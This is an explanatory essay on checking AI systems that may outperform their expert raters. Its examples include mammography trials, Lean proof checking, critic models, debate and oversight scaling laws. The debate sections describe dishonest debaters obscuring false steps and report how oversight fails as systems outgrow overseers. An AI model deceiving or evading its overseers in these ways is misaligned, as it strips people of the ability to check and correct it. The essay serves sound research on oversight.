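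In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, left out the results, and asked 12 models whether each design was sound. The models approved 92% of the proposals from papers that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74% of those from papers rated unsound. When told to be strict, they approved only about 20% of the unsound proposals, but also just 36% of the sound ones. Their average success rate across the two groups was about 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, so strictness changed how often the models approved proposals but not how well they distinguished sound from unsound ones.

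The conference reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But 12 researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without the results, and the models approved 65% of the ones the researchers called unsound. These labels are expert opinions too, so a model could be right and still be marked wrong. This seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

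### Waiting for the outcome

Where an outcome exists, a builder doesn't have to decide who is the better judge. A Swedish breast screening trial shows what using outcomes takes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every scan, with screening where an AI system sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists look for cancers. There were 53,043 women in the group with AI support and 52,872 in the group without, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

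The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening didn't find and that was diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that chance could explain. The medical reference service epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, screening cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

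Even outcomes need careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the extra 76 had all been harmless, growing too slowly ever to cause trouble, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%, because every extra cancer found counts as a success. Evidence from the trial suggests they were not all harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a real benefit. Following the women for longer would show whether late-stage cancers become rarer.

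The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI is alone. A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, scored both radiologists and an AI system on past scans against biopsies and two years of follow-up. The first radiologist to read a scan caught 63.7% of the cancers, and the two readers together, with a further review when they disagreed, caught 73.9%. If the first reader's verdicts had been used as the correct labels, a system that found every cancer would have been marked wrong on about 36 of every 100 cancers.

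The main drawback of outcome labels is the wait. Women joined the Swedish trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancer appeared in January 2026, after AI systems had changed a great deal. A builder can shorten the wait by using old cases whose outcomes hospitals already know, as the Danish study did. But the system's training data may include published cases, so Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones for their final test.

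### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check a proof independently, sometimes in minutes. The label "proved" then doesn't depend on whether a mathematician found the argument convincing or could even follow it.

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker, as the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves roughly 400 papers for people to check, and a tired reader can miss a sign error that a proof checker would catch. The three withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they reflect only errors found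 within a day.

Experts still have to check the formal statement, partly because some of Lean's conventions are surprising. Dividing any number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A careless formal statement can therefore be true for reasons unrelated to the theorem. It can also make contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Paying specialists to check only the statement and its definitions saves a lot of money, because these may fill one page when the proof fills a hundred.

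A checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. It labels only one property of the work, and experts may be the only source of labels for its other properties.

### Raters with a model's help

Most work can't be checked against a quick outcome or a formal proof. One response is to keep the expert as the rater and have a model point out possible mistakes. This can help because confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. Suppose an expert alone finds 30 of 100 flaws. If a model critic points to 60% of the other 70 and the expert confirms four-fifths of those, the expert now catches about 64.

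An early test was OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). For code with mistakes a model had made naturally, people preferred the trained critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also invented bugs, and human reviewers were still useful because, working with the critic, they caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

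The newer evidence is more mixed. Cecil and Freedman's study couldn't show whether GPT-5's comments corrected the medical experts or misled them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. In both, the AI mostly marks a spot on an image for the clinician to look at. It is less clear how much experts gain when the model's comment is a long argument.

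Experts who use AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the fall. If AI did cause it, a builder who gives raters an AI critic could gradually lose the unaided judgements needed to check that critic.

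A critic also helps little with mistakes it shares with the system. If both come from the same developer and learned from similar data, the critic may list only minor problems, and the expert, reassured, may approve a serious error.

### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who doesn't know the subject can still pick the right answer by seeing which side's claims withstand rebuttal.

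*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judges could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

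Those gains are large, but the debaters were only what Ned Hall calls database-experts, who have more information than the judge, and a verified quotation gives the judge some of that information. A quotation can't make up the difference in the same way when the system is an analyst-expert, which reasons better from the same evidence, so the experiment is weaker evidence about that case.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on real disputes about COVID-19. People who heard two models argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate in judging the claims than people who heard from a single model adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. Their judgments could be scored because health researchers could already assess all of the claims.

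*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how oversight fares as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, by having models of different strengths play oversight games and fitting curves to the results. For a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and only about 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would be expected to take about 91% of the points. The games are simple stand-ins for real oversight, and the success rates depend on the rules.

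An old theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the honest one can't find the false step in reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers rules under which the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in estimating its parts don't change the conclusion. Many arguments in medicine or law may not meet this condition.

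On present evidence, debate is a reasonable way to help a judge who lacks information, and a gamble for a judge who lacks ability.

### How to tell when a rater has been outgrown

The most direct test of whether a system is more accurate than its rater is to check the items on which they disagree. On yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the system is more accurate if and only if it is right in more than half of them. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. For example, if the rater is right 87% of the time and the system 95%, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 167 of 1,000 items, and the system will be right on 74% of those. Settling a random 50 of these disagreements would usually be enough to show which is more accurate. The evidence used to settle them has to come from an outcome, a document or a calculation, not from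 another expert of the same kind.

Scores can give earlier warning of problems with the labels. One sign is that newer models stop improving on the expert labels but keep improving on items with independent answer keys. Another is that the best models' errors are concentrated on items with doubtful labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this for the five most accurate models on each benchmark it studies. When several models agree on an answer that contradicts the label, that is a reason to recheck the item, and HLE-Verified used agreement this way, but models also share mistakes.

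A builder can also test raters by planting errors. For example, a specialist could insert a serious flaw into 20 of 40 sound answers from the system, and the builder could count how many the raters catch. If raters find the flaws in a weak model's work but miss them in a strong model's, they are no longer usefully checking the strong model. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than the system's own, so catching them is only mildly reassuring, but missing many of them is strong evidence that the raters can't reliably check the system's work.

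It makes little sense to say that a system outperforms its raters when the labels record only preferences. In *A Designer-Annotated Multi-Dimensional Preference Dataset* (2026), five people compared AI-generated designs, and a single rater matched the panel's majority 74% of the time on average. The paper treats model accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked answers or faulty labels. A model that predicts the panel's majority better than individual members do has learned what the panel likes, but there is no further fact about the designs for it to get right. TASTE, the benchmark of safety research proposals, is harder to classify because a proposal may be good or bad regardless of what researchers prefer.

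### What experts can still supply

Someone has to choose the questions, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the researchers formulated the problem that the agent worked on. Experts can also decide what would count as an answer before they see one. Physicians could not match MAI-DxO's diagnoses, but they wrote the rubric used to grade them, including the rule that a diagnosis passes if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. That rule is partly a value judgement, and being worse at diagnosis doesn't disqualify a physician from making it.

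Experts can also check parts of an answer that they couldn't have produced whole. A historian may be unable to assess a model's statistical analysis of old tax records but can say whether it misread the records. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) turns this into a way of measuring accuracy. Suppose a patient's illness belongs to one of five specialties and no physician knows all five. The builder picks a specialty at random and asks someone from it whether the illness is theirs. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" only rules one option out, but it is still useful, because a correct system will never choose the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong one will choose it about a quarter of the time, since there are four wrong options. With *K* options,

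accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × (share of answers that match the ruled-out option)

If the system picks the ruled-out specialty in 5% of these cases, its accuracy is about 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. At that accuracy, the builder needs nearly five times as many of these partial labels as full ones for the same precision, but full labels may be impossible to get. The estimate assumes each specialist is right about their own field, which the builder can test on patients whose diagnosis is already known.
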